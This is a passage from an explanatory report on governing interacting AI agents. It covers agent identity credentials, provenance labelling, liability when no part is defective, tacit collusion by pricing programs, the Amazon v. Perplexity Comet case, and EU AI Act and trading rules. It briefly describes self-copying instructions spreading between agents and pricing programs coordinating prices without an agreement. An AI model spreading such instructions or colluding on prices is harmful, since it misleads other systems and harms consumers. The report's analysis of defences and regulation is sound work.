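Fair shares, fines and reputations all depend on knowing which agents belong to whom. Moltbook had 88 registered agents per owner, so a count of accounts can greatly overstate the number of people behind them. In a verified identity system, a trusted issuer gives each agent a digital credential that links it to a responsible person or organisation, and other services can check the credential before dealing with the agent. This makes Sybil attacks harder and helps investigators trace harm to an owner.

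Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. But Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents in general. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. Cancelling a credential is also difficult because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it.

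Credentials that name an agent's owner reduce the owner's privacy, because websites can record the name and combine their records. They could link a person's search for cancer clinics to their search for a divorce lawyer and their job applications. Cryptography can reduce this problem by letting people prove one fact without revealing others, for example that a buyer has enough money but not how much. A system could also give each person a different pseudonym on each site. A site could then allow one vote per person without learning any names, but if it banned someone for fraud, other sites would not know that the same person had joined them.

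Records of where content came from can reveal when sources that appear independent have copied one another. In *taint tracing*, software labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label attached as agents pass the data on. Such a label could have shown Bing that the claim about Bard's closure came from another chatbot. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite evidence that labelling agents' messages slowed the spread of instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent.

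Labels work only if every service preserves them, and they disappear when someone retypes the text. Publishers can also sign the tools they offer to agents, so agents can check who released them. Neither method shows whether content is true. Germain could have put a valid signature on his false article about the hot dog contest.

### Who pays when no part is defective?

A court often asks whether harm would have happened without the defendant's action. In the threshold example, removing any one of the three services would have prevented the loss. But if a fourth service also adds 4, the total is 16, and removing one leaves 12, still over the limit of 10. Each operator can then truthfully say that the loss would have happened without its service.

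Some legal systems relax this test when several causes combine, but the victim still has to find the operators and obtain evidence. Each organisation usually records only what happens in its own systems, so Reid and colleagues recommend shared logs that each participant signs and nobody can secretly alter. Such logs would record what happened, but would not settle how much each operator should pay.

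One approach, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For a flooded queue, that is probably the queue's owner, who can change its rules. In the Whopper case, the same principle would burden Wikipedia, because its surest way to prevent such jokes would be to restrict editing.

New EU product liability rules will apply to products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The victim must still show that at least one product was defective. The rules cover only injury, damage to property and lost data, so they wouldn't help someone whose only loss was paying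 too much. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law has a similar gap. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts have held that sellers who merely watch and match each other's prices have not made such an agreement. EU law also prohibits looser forms of coordination, called *concerted practices*, but allows a company to adapt independently to what its competitors do. So tacit collusion between pricing programs probably breaks neither rule.

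The law against price fixing applies when people use programs to carry out an agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers through pricing software. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing programs that competitors share, but only when there is a conspiracy or one party coerces another into adopting a price.

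Regulators could instead act on market outcomes, as the program in the Cournot experiment did. They would not have to prove an agreement between sellers, but they might punish a seller whose only reason for specialising in a product was that it could make it cheaply.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In the best-known dispute over who answers for an agent's actions, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon through a user's account. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop this shopping. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that the company had broken federal and California computer crime law by continuing after Amazon told it to stop.

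The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that order and then overturned it on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court treated the assistant in Comet as a tool and held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The assistant runs in a browser on the user's machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon directly.

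The ruling still lets Amazon set rules for its site through its terms of service. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its decision to the facts before it, so a case about an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers might end differently. The court's reasoning also leaves a gap for interaction failures. If thousands of shoppers' agents overloaded a shop together, they would count legally as thousands of customers who had each made a modest number of visits.

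Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the new evidence shows that those servers do more than the appeals court assumed, the question of who accesses Amazon could reopen. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

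### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates individual systems, but it includes a few duties about how systems interact. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must document how their systems interact with other AI systems. They must also make their systems resilient to errors arising from these interactions and, where relevant, analyse the interactions after release. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. Most pricing programs and shopping agents don't count as high-risk, so the duties won't cover them. The Act also requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines to people, but not to other companies' agents.

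The United States has no comparable general law. Other countries have published guidance, such as Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents, which is voluntary.

Finance has the strictest rules on interaction. US brokers must check automated orders against preset limits before the orders reach an exchange. EU trading venues must be able to halt trading and give members a place to test trading programs. Both the US and the EU prohibit spoofing. Regulators can enforce these rules because trading venues and brokers control who may trade, whereas nobody controls access to the web as a whole.

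### The case against heavy controls

Whoever controls access can use safety as a reason to exclude competitors. Perplexity argued that Amazon sued to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the appeals court overturned the ban, writing that it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Requiring agents to prove their identity could have a similar effect. Large companies can issue credentials to their own agents, but someone who runs a free agent at home has no obvious issuer.

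Automatic enforcement also punishes innocent people, especially when real offences are rare. Suppose 10 of a marketplace's 1,000 sellers collude, and a program detects 90 per cent of colluders but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sellers. It will flag 9 colluders and about 50 honest sellers, so about 85 per cent of the sellers it flags will be innocent. A small seller may go out of business before its appeal is decided, while a large one can afford to wait.

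Openness also lets people correct many errors. The editing rules that allowed pranksters to add toenail clippings to Wikipedia's description of the Whopper also allowed other people to remove them. Wikipedia's fairly light controls on bots work partly because anyone can restore an old version of a page. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can't on its own reverse a payment or recover leaked data once either has reached another company. The case for requiring a person's approval is therefore stronger before an agent sends money than before it corrects a spelling mistake.
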